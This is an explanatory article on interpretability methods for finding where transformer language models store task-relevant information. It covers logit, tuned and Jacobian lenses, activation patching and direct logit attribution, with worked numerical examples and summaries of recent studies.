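# Methods for locating task-relevant information in transformer residual streams

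## What does it mean for information to be stored at a place in the residual stream?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position in the sequence, the network keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream at that position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

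Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know where in the residual stream a model stores the information a task requires. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly, then somewhere between the question and the answer, its residual stream vectors must begin to depend on which answer is right. Researchers look for that place with vocabulary readouts, logit attribution by position, counts of where activations peak, vector norms, trained probes and activation patching. These methods can point to different places in the same model, partly because they test different meanings of "stored".

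### How the vector at a position comes about

The description that most later work uses comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Each layer then contains two kinds of component: attention heads, of which there are usually many, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). A component takes the current vector as input, computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the stream. In the field's vocabulary, components "read from" the stream and "write to" it. If e is the embedding at a position, a₁ the summed output of the heads in layer 1 and m₁ the output of that layer's MLP, then after L layers the vector there is

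x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L.

Components change the residual stream only by adding to it, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers until some component adds a vector that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found that some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may cancel what they detect.

Information moves between positions only through attention heads. A head working at position i multiplies the vector at each position j by a matrix to get a "value" vector. It averages these value vectors using nonnegative weights that sum to one, multiplies the average by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position i. These two matrices determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The weights determine where it attends, and they depend on how well a "query" vector, computed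 at position i with a third matrix, matches a "key" vector, computed at position j with a fourth. In language models that generate text from left to right, j never exceeds i, so information moves only forward in the text.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector at that position to a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and maps the result back to the size of the stream. The MLP at position 7 has no access to position 6, so if the vector at position 7 carries information about the token at position 6, an attention head must have moved it there.

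Before a component reads the vector, the model rescales it with layer normalisation. This subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Many current models use a simpler variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the usual design, the component receives a rescaled copy and the stream keeps its original values. Everything in the procedure except the division is the same for all inputs, so analysts can merge it into the neighbouring matrices. The division is harder to remove because the divisor depends on the whole vector. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so division turns it into (0.85, 1.13). If another component adds 10 to the first coordinate, the vector becomes (13, 4) and the divisor rises to 9.62. The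 next component then receives 0.42 in the second coordinate instead of 1.13, even though that coordinate is still 4 in the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the vector is that token's logit. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Studies of yes-or-no tasks usually report the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A difference of 4.5 means the correct answer is about 90 times as probable as the wrong one.

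To predict the next token, the model applies the unembedding to the last position of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that this position has had access to every earlier token through attention, and that its final vector is the only one from which the model can produce the next token. The answer must therefore reach that vector by the final layer, but ten layers earlier, attention heads may not yet have copied it to the last position.

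### Layer, position and direction

Most localisation methods score sites, where a site is one layer at one position. An 80-layer model that reads a 1,000-token prompt has 80,000 sites. Each layer adds to the stream, so neighbouring sites at the same position share most of their content. What a component writes at layer 5 will usually still be there at layer 6 and may remain at layer 60. Finding information at a site therefore does not show that the model computed it at that layer.

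The vector at a site can hold many pieces of information at once, in different directions. To measure how much of a direction the vector contains, one takes its dot product with a vector of length one in that direction, multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 of the vector's dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces of the same site without interfering. However, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. Unrelated pieces of information may then have to occupy partly overlapping directions.

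The individual coordinates of the vector are, in theory, arbitrary. If one rotated the whole space and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, though every coordinate would have a new value. However, the abstract of Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates do have special significance in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. The paper rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. A coordinate can therefore be a meaningful direction, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

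### Why a position need not be about its own token

The vector above the word "Tower" roughly represents that word at the start of the model, but it carries other information in later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, describes the first-layer stream as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the same position has to support a prediction of the next token. In between, attention heads add information from anywhere earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues preferred the name "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because the stream often devotes subspaces to tokens other than the current one.

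Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much information from different tokens mixes in BERT, an older model whose heads attend both forwards and backwards. They computed how sensitive each position's vector was to small changes in each input token and expressed the sensitivities as shares of the total. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases. The last-layer vectors still mostly kept their tokens' identities, since a learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input token in the sentence, identified the right token 93% of the time.

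Some evidence suggests that residual connections, which add each component's input to its output, help keep information about a token's identity at that token's position. In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) trained six-layer models on three-digit addition and removed some of these connections. With fewer connections, they saw more correlation between activations at different positions. They do not regard this result as definitive, and they sometimes saw such correlations in intact models too.

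An experiment in vision shows more cleanly that a position can hold information about the rest of the input. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer transformer that counts objects in an image, using square patches of the image as tokens. They compared an image containing objects A and B with one containing only A, where the patch containing A was the same in both. When they copied that patch's middle-layer vector from the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's count changed from 1 to 2. The vector at A's position must therefore have differed between the images in some way that reflected the rest of the picture.

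### Additive, but not linear

The formula for the running sum is exact, so for any single run of a model, a vector late in the stream can be written as the sum of every component's contribution to it. Elhage and colleagues also call the stream's structure deeply linear, because each component begins with a linear map from the stream and ends with a linear map back into it.

In his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt disputes the usefulness of that description. Adding a vector v to the stream at layer 10 does not change the vector at layer 20 by v, or by some simple function of v, as it would if the stream were linear in the sense that matters for interventions. The components in between take the altered vector as input and compute different outputs: the MLPs apply non-linear functions, the normalisation divides by a different number, and attention at the altered position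 may shift to other tokens. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest, so being a sum cannot be what makes a network easy to analyse.

In a small example, two early components each write 1 along some direction, so the stream holds 2 there, which splits exactly into the two contributions. A later neuron outputs the amount by which this value exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. With both contributions, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either one reduces the output to 0. Each contribution therefore seems responsible for the whole output, and their effects add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

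Elhage's sum and Hewitt's objection are compatible, because the sum describes one run and the objection concerns what would happen in another. Hewitt accepts one real case of linearity, which is that the logits depend linearly on the normalised last-layer vector. He also accepts that adding vectors at earlier layers often works in experiments on trained models, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easy to learn. However, the architecture does not guarantee that it will work. This matters for any method that treats a middle-layer vector as if it were a last-layer one.

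Some recent models alter the sum of layer outputs in the residual stream. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a pair of large open-weight models, describes a stream widened into several parallel vectors. At every layer, a learned matrix mixes these vectors before the layer's output is added to them. Each row and each column of the matrix sums to one, so the total over the vectors still accumulates layer outputs. However, each output's weight depends on the input, and no single vector is a plain running sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a bigger change, in which each layer receives a weighted combination of earlier outputs, with new weights computed for every token. Most published methods assume the plain sum, but researchers have begun to adapt the analysis. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) selects interpretability tools that carry over to several parallel streams.

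### Present, readable and used

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", one could say that the vector at the position of "Tower" in some middle layer stores the city. This could mean three things.

Information is present if some decoder can recover it. To test this, a researcher could collect the corresponding vectors for many landmarks, fit a classifier that names the city, and test it on landmarks it has not seen. Information is readable if it can be expressed in the model's own output vocabulary. The researcher can check this without any training by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the middle-layer vector and seeing whether "Paris" gets a high score. Information is used if the model's answer depends on it. To test this, the researcher replaces the vector with the one from a prompt about the Colosseum and checks whether the answer changes from Paris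 to Rome.

Readable information is always present, since the unembedding is itself a decoder. Used information is also present, though a particular classifier may fail to find it. If swapping two vectors reliably changes the answer to the matching city, something in the vectors must distinguish the cities. But information that is present is not necessarily readable or used.

Saying only that information is present at a place in the residual stream is a weak claim. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) counts information about X as present in Y whenever their mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is above zero. Here H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. But the embeddings of a prompt together identify every token in it, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the answer from them by itself, before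 the model had computed anything. A claim of presence therefore needs to name the kind of decoder, and most researchers choose a linear one.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have drawn similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort ideas of representation into three levels: a state that carries information, a state whose information is useful or in a usable format, and a state that the system actually uses. Their example of information in an unusable format is the retina's output, which determines what object a person is looking at but needs much further processing before a simple decoder could identify the object. Their "usable" is broader than "readable" as defined above. If a linear classifier can recover the city from a direction that barely affects the unembedding's output, the information would be usable in their sense but not readable.

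Yetman counts a state as a representation if it carries information, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. He does not say that all four conditions are necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink at the printing works, but someone who finds their way with the map uses only the information about the streets.

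Trained models contain a good deal of information that can be decoded but has little effect on their behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on nested brackets. Simple decoders recover how deeply nested each bracket is, even on sequences unlike the training data, but erasing the directions those decoders use has almost no effect on behaviour. The models depend more on attention heads that attend from each closing bracket to the most recent bracket still open.

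Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found that a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, encodes a conversation partner's expertise well before the layers where changing it has much effect. They had the model play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations between people of four levels of expertise, who never stated their credentials. A linear classifier trying to identify the partner's level from the vectors just before a speaker's turn did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for chance. They then added the difference between two levels of expertise to the stream and measured the confidence of another classifier at the last layer. Adding the difference at layer 8 moved that confidence 1% of the way from one level to the other, while adding it at layer 36 moved it 86%. This measures how much of the difference reaches the last layer more directly than whether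 the reply changes. But next-token predictions showed the same pattern, with late interventions replacing about one in three of the five likeliest tokens and interventions at layer 8 replacing almost none. The study covers one model and a small synthetic corpus, so the exact layers may not carry over to other models.

In the counting model of Huang and Chang, exchanging middle-layer vectors at object patches could change the model's count, even though a linear classifier recovered the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, the classifier exceeded 90% accuracy on object patches, but exchanging those vectors no longer had any effect. After the last attention layer, it cannot have an effect, because no remaining component can move information from an object's patch to the position that outputs the count.

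The residual stream can also contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that language models can encode which of two things causes the other without expressing it in their yes-or-no answers.

### An example with four positions

An example with numbers small enough to check by hand makes the distinctions easier to keep apart. A hypothetical model is answering a yes-or-no question, and we stop it at a middle layer. The prompt has four positions, and the vector at each position has three coordinates, which stand for three directions in a real stream. Position 1 holds a start token that opens every prompt, and the model gives its answer from position 4.

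| Position | Vector for a "yes" prompt | Vector for a "no" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start token) | (12, 0, 0) | (12, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |
| 4 (answer slot) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) |

The layers still to come turn these vectors into a logit difference, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", by a fixed rule:

logit difference = (second coordinate at position 4) + 2 × (third coordinate at position 2 + third coordinate at position 3).

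This gives 0.5 + 2 × (2 + 0) = 4.5 for the "yes" prompt and −0.5 + 2 × (−2 + 0) = −4.5 for the "no" prompt. The model answers both correctly and with equal confidence.

A single attention head could implement the rule. At position 4, it splits its attention equally between positions 2 and 3, averages their third coordinates, multiplies the average by four and adds the result to the second coordinate at position 4. The unembedding then takes that coordinate as the logit difference. Unlike a real model, the example has no normalisation and its later layers are linear.

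The vector in the answer slot changes only slightly between the two prompts. The vectors at positions 2 and 3 change much more, each in a different direction, and the longest vector in the table does not change at all. Which of these positions stores the model's answer, and in which direction?

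## At which positions and layers can the answer already be read in the model's own vocabulary?

The logit lens tests whether information is readable at a given position and layer by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the vector there. The resulting scores show which tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the stream.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). If h(ℓ, i) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, the lens computes

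logits(ℓ, i) = W_U · norm(h(ℓ, i)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U the unembedding. Doing this at every site produces a map with positions along one axis and layers along the other. Each cell holds either the highest-scoring token or the score of a token that the researcher has chosen. "Per-position logit attribution" can refer to this map, but it can also refer to a different calculation, which splits the final logit into contributions from earlier positions.

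nostalgebraist mapped a 48-layer version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of a suitable type, and a good guess often appeared well before the last layer. Where the text read "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an intermediate layer's best continuation was "oreceptor", which later became the correct "oregressive". Some predictions formed much later. In a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, although the model had the whole phrase available to copy.

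*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the lens gave general continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is neither in the prompt nor a sensible next word, so the lens can reveal an intermediate step as well as the upcoming output.

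### Choices that change the map

Suppose that at some site the lens gives "the" a raw logit of 9, "yes" 6 and "no" 4, with every other token lower. "Yes" ranks second, and the logit difference between "yes" and "no" is 2, which makes "yes" about seven times as probable as "no". A map of top tokens would show only "the" at this site, while a map restricted to "yes" and "no" would show "yes".

A token's raw logit can rise for reasons unrelated to whether it is the right answer. For example, a yes-or-no question may raise the logits of both "yes" and "no", and subtracting one logit from the other removes this shared increase. A token's rank compares it with the whole vocabulary but doesn't show how far apart the logits are. Comparing only candidate answers makes weak signals easier to detect, but the top candidate may rank only thousandth in the full vocabulary.

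At each site, researchers can also subtract each token's average probability over many prompts from its probability for the prompt at hand. This removes tokens that score highly whatever the question, such as punctuation and words from the prompt's fixed format. It also removes real information that is the same in every prompt.

In the four-position example, the unembedding takes the second coordinate as the logit difference between "yes" and "no". For the "yes" prompt, the lens gives 0, 0, 3 and 0.5 at the four positions, so at position 3 "yes" is about 20 times as probable as "no". But the later layers take only the third coordinate from position 3, which is zero, so changing the 3 to −3 would not change the model's answer. The lens gives 0 at position 2, although that position supplies 4 of the final logit difference of 4.5.

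Averaging would not correct this, because the second coordinate averages zero over the two prompts at every position. The example leaves out normalisation, which would make the contrast smaller. Dividing each vector by its root mean square would turn the 3 into 1.64 and the 0.5 into 0.77, so the value at position 3 would be about twice the value at position 4 instead of six times.

A real model could easily produce a vector like the one at position 3, because it predicts the next token at every position in the prompt. If position 3 is a question mark, the model may predict that "Yes" or "No" comes next, and may even predict the right one. The prompt continues with "Answer:" instead, and later positions need not use that prediction.

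### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction that means "yes" at the last layer means the same in earlier layers. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation. The lens would then give nonsense, even though no information had been lost. Residual connections make such rotations less likely but don't rule them out. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both meant to correct for such changes by transforming the vector before the unembedding is applied.

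The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b, and computes W_U · norm(A h + b). Researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust A and b until the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions at the same position as closely as possible. Because this training rewards predicting the output from any information in h, the lens is good at anticipating the output but less good at revealing intermediate steps.

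*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layer numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. To answer "red" to one prompt, the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave only uninterpretable fragments below layer 58, and "Mars" and then "red" in later layers. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of b, which is the same for every input, so its readings there depended little on the prompt.

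The Jacobian lens, which the same study introduced, derives its matrix from the model's own later layers. A small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t alters the last-layer vectors at t and at later positions t′. If the change is small enough, its effect is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Averaging this matrix over positions and 1,000 passages of text gives one matrix for each layer:

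J_ℓ = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over passages, t and t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens computes W_U · norm(J_ℓ h). If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The tuned lens estimates what the model will output at the current position, while the Jacobian lens estimates which tokens a vector would make more likely, at that position or later, on average across contexts.

We can work this out by hand for the four-position example if the later layers contain only the attention head described earlier. Adding one unit to the second coordinate at any position raises the logit difference at that position by 1 and has no effect elsewhere. Adding one unit to the third coordinate raises the logit difference at position 4 by 2 if done at position 2 or 3, and has no effect if done at position 1 or 4. The third coordinate's average effect over the four positions is therefore also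 1. So, apart from an overall scale, the Jacobian lens adds the second and third coordinates.

| Lens reading for the "yes" prompt | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Jacobian lens | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The Jacobian lens reveals position 2, which the logit lens missed. Position 3 still has the highest score because the averaged matrix also includes effects on the prediction at position 3 itself, which are irrelevant to the answer.

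The Anthropic researchers also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the text nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest in all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets, including the multi-step questions. *J-Space* reports that in the Gemma example, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider".

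An independent attempt to replicate the advantage on GPT-2 failed. The attempt used a Jacobian lens fitted to 30 passages, and later to 150, and tested on 60 other prompts. The main measure was the rank each lens gave the model's top prediction for the next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse, by 8 to 9 nats, in a test at layer 9 of GPT-2 small that used the tokens up to five places later in the text. A difference of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

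The main result is consistent with the original study, which also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The test on later tokens is stronger evidence against the lens because it is closer to the lens's purpose. However, the replication did not test the original study's claim that the lens recovers intermediate steps that the model does not write out. Both GPT-2 models are also tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 355 million parameters.

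The same experiments showed that rank measures can mislead. When the replication set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, the Jacobian lens appeared to perform better at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of the same nine tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that gives high scores to common tokens regardless of the prompt can achieve good ranks without revealing anything about the vector.

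### Reading numbers from a row of dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) makes the most detailed recent use of a layer-by-position map. It tests DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, but the prompt included a run of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, between the question and the answer.

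The filler improved accuracy on these sums from 21.1% to 24.1% for DeepSeek and from 27.3% to 35.6% for Kimi. On puzzles that define variables in terms of one another, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Filler before the question did not help, which fits the idea that the models use filler positions to process the question, since a position cannot receive information from later text. In DeepSeek's layer 40, 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question without filler. With filler, 3–4% went to the question and 13–18% to the filler.

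To find the numbers, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every site and looked only at numeric tokens. They then counted how often the top number was exactly right. These are the best sites in DeepSeek, for prompts with ten dots that the model answered correctly:

| Number | Best position | Best layer | Prompts in which it was the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
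| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Their sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first number was most readable at the start of the filler region, the second further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Kimi showed the same general pattern. In DeepSeek, a Jacobian lens gave the same best site as the logit lens for all three numbers, with success rates within two percentage points. The exact positions were less stable. The best position for the second number moved by four tokens when the researchers repeated the analysis on the original 8-bit DeepSeek instead of the version they had first used, whose weights were compressed to 4 bits.

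### Do the readable positions affect the answer?

A number could be readable at a filler position without affecting the answer, like the 3 in the four-position example. Brauer and colleagues tested for this in DeepSeek with a form of activation patching. At chosen filler positions, in every layer, they replaced the keys and values, which the model stores for later positions to use, with those from a run on another prompt.

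The test for the first number used 405 pairs of prompts that differed only in the first element. For example, the recipient prompt might ask for gold plus carbon (85) and the donor prompt for tungsten plus carbon (80). If the filler carries the first number, the transplant should make 80 more likely in the gold run. With 50 dots, the filler region had 53 positions. At 12 of these, in at least one layer, the first number was the top numeric token in more than 15% of correctly answered prompts.

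| Positions transplanted | Improvement in the rank of the donor's answer | Runs that output the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places (from 88 to 18) | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |

The 12 readable positions gave 93% of the full effect on rank, while more than three times as many other positions gave little. For the second number, 16 readable positions gave 85% of the full effect. This is good evidence that the positions found with the map matter.

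However, the 93% is a share of the change in rank. The 12 positions achieved about 60% of the full effect on how often the model output the donor's answer, though this estimate is based on few cases. Even replacing the entire filler region rarely made the model output the donor's answer, so the model probably has other routes from the question to the answer. Transplants had somewhat larger effects when the model had to retrieve only one fact. In that case, with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 and became the output in 13% of runs.

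The experiment also provides stronger evidence about positions than about layers or directions. The transplant carried over everything in the stored keys and values, including anything the lens could not decode, so the model may depend on some other representation of the first number at the same 12 positions.

### Finding the numbers without knowing them

Brauer and colleagues had to know the right numbers in advance to draw these maps, but they also built a procedure that does not require this. They applied the logit lens to every filler position in layers 30 to 60, subtracted each token's average probability over prompts at that site, and summed the remaining scores across sites. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it which numbers the first model had been using, without showing it the question or the answer.

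Subtracting the average usually helped. When the filler was ten dots, it raised the share of DeepSeek prompts for which Sonnet named both atomic numbers in its top two guesses from 73.8% to 82.4%. But when the filler was a counting sequence, it lowered Haiku's success rate within ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%. Counting makes digits common at every filler position, so the subtraction also suppressed digits that were part of the sum.

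Without a judge, both atomic numbers were among the top two numeric tokens in only 35.2% of DeepSeek prompts. With Sonnet as the judge, it named both numbers in 82.3%. The researchers checked whether Sonnet was guessing. When they gave it the token list from a different prompt, it almost never named the right pair. When they removed all tokens except numbers, its success rate fell to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the two right numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2%.

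They conclude that the judge mostly selects from numbers already in the list. That seems right in most cases, but 39.2% is high for a list without the right numbers. The lists also contained names of elements, and a judge given "uranium" can supply 92 itself. Part of the judged score therefore reflects which elements the model represented, whether or not it had retrieved their atomic numbers. The variable puzzles avoid this problem because nothing in the list hints at the values. On these puzzles, the lens alone found the intermediate value in 82.1% of prompts, and the judges improved this by only half a point.

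The procedure also showed that when DeepSeek answered wrongly, it had usually recalled both atomic numbers but failed to add them. The sum was among its top two numbers in 21.7% of correctly answered prompts and 2.0% of wrongly answered ones, while the atomic numbers remained readable. Both atomic numbers reached the top two more often when the answer was wrong (55% of prompts against 34%) because the sum less often took one of the two places, so a token's rank can improve just because a competing token has dropped out.

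Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks whose intermediate steps have short, definite names, and to models that have not learned to hide their computation. They examined the vectors of two models in depth and those of a third on one task.

### Information that doesn't appear in the vocabulary

A blank area in the early layers of a lens map may mean that the vectors are in a form the lens cannot read, or that the model has not yet computed anything it could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open which explanation is right for roughly the first third of the model, where even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise.

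In the final layers, the prediction of the next token can displace everything else, so looking only at those layers can miss task-relevant information. In one experiment from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word.

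Other information has no single token to represent it. The concept of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a model's input, appears in the Jacobian lens as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which a reader must put together. In the filler study, one list of tokens began with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune". The number 93 was fourth, and "Np", the chemical symbol for neptunium, was seventh. A search for the English word "neptunium" would have found nothing. The researchers therefore also accepted Chinese words and fragments of words for the names of cities and elements.

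Vectors can also change a model's behaviour without resembling any answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors. Each is a model's average residual vector after prompts with worked examples of a task, minus its average after prompts without them. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

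Nadaf tested two methods on each of the 72 combinations. Adding the vector counted as a success if it produced the right answer in more than 10% of cases. The logit lens, applied without the added vector, counted as a success if its top ten tokens included the answer's first token in more than 10% of cases at its best layer. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations, only adding the vector succeeded in 10, only the lens succeeded in 3, and both failed in 1. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the right capital 88% of the time when Nadaf added the vector at layer 4, but the lens never found the capital in more than 5.6% of prompts.

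Two follow-up tests tried stronger decoders. A simplified tuned lens closed only 1 of the 14 gaps counted in that analysis. It could rescale and shift each coordinate but not rotate the space, so the answers may still have been present in a rotated form. A small neural network trained to recover the answers succeeded in 5 of the 10 combinations where only adding the vector had worked.

The 10 combinations are weaker evidence of hidden answers than they seem. The best lens result for capitals came from layer 32, Llama's last, where the lens reproduces the model's output. Without the function vector, the model was rarely about to name the capital, so there may have been no answer to find. The two scores also have different criteria, since the lens had to find the answer's first token, while a steered reply passed if it contained the answer anywhere in its first few tokens. In a task that asked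 for a word's first letter, a reply that just repeated the word would have passed.

Nadaf's other finding is more convincing. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the function vectors, the top tokens were unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks where adding the vector worked more than 90% of the time. A vector that makes a model put verbs into the past tense need not point towards any particular verb. How much adding the vector helped the lens depended on the model. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, adding the vector for naming the colours of objects raised the lens's success from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base version of Llama, the capitals stayed almost as hard to read as before.

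Even information that the model uses in ordinary text can be missing from the Jacobian lens. Anthropic researchers gave Claude the same passage with two questions. When they asked for the next word, Claude chose one that fitted the passage's past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while Claude was still reading the passage.

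## Which earlier positions supply the answer's score?

A lens map shows what the vector at each position would predict. To find where the answer's score comes from, researchers use direct logit attribution, which starts from the final vector at the answer position and splits the answer's logit into the parts that each component wrote. They can split each attention head's part again by source position, the position the head copied from. This is the other calculation called "per-position logit attribution".

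### Splitting the final logit

The final vector x at the answer position is the sum of the embedding and every component's output. Let w be the unembedding row for "yes" minus the row for "no", with the final normalisation's learned weights multiplied in. Let ρ be the root mean square by which the normalisation divides x. Then

logit difference = w · x / ρ.

The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so each component contributes w · (its output) / ρ. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), Gao and Gao added up these contributions for every head and MLP in a 4-billion-parameter model. The total differed from the model's own logit difference by 0.045 on average.

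A head's output is also a sum, in which position j supplies its value vector v, multiplied by the attention weight α and the head's output matrix O. The contribution of position j through head h is therefore

c(h, j) = α(h, j) × w · (O_h v(h, j)) / ρ.

Summing c(h, j) over all heads h gives position j's total direct contribution to the answer's score. The embedding and the MLPs don't read directly from earlier positions, so their contributions belong to the answer position itself.

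In the four-position example, w picks out the second coordinate and ρ is 1. The transformed value at each position is four times its third coordinate, which the one remaining head adds to the answer slot. For the "yes" prompt, this gives:

| Position | Attention weight | Transformed value | Direct contribution | Logit lens reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
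| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 (already in the slot) | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.5 | |

Attribution assigns nearly the whole score to position 2 and none to position 3, whereas the lens pointed to position 3. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the head doesn't copy the coordinate that produced the lens reading at position 3. Earlier components put the 0.5 into the answer slot, and a full attribution would also split that 0.5 among those components and their source positions.

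### Subject and relation in factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, introduced the split by source position to study how models complete sentences such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They tested 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. For each head, they compared the contributions from the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of").

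Some heads, called subject heads, drew more than ten times as much of the right answer's logit from the subject as from the relation. They raise the logits of facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and they raise the logits of many country names with little regard to the subject. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. MLPs at the last position also raise the logits of many countries at once. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it is the one answer that all these contributions raise, even though most of them could not single it out alone.

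The model's other top predictions support this account. After the Colosseum prompt, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country unconnected to the Colosseum, and Rome is connected to it but isn't a country. Subject heads also act when their information is irrelevant. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score of "basketball".

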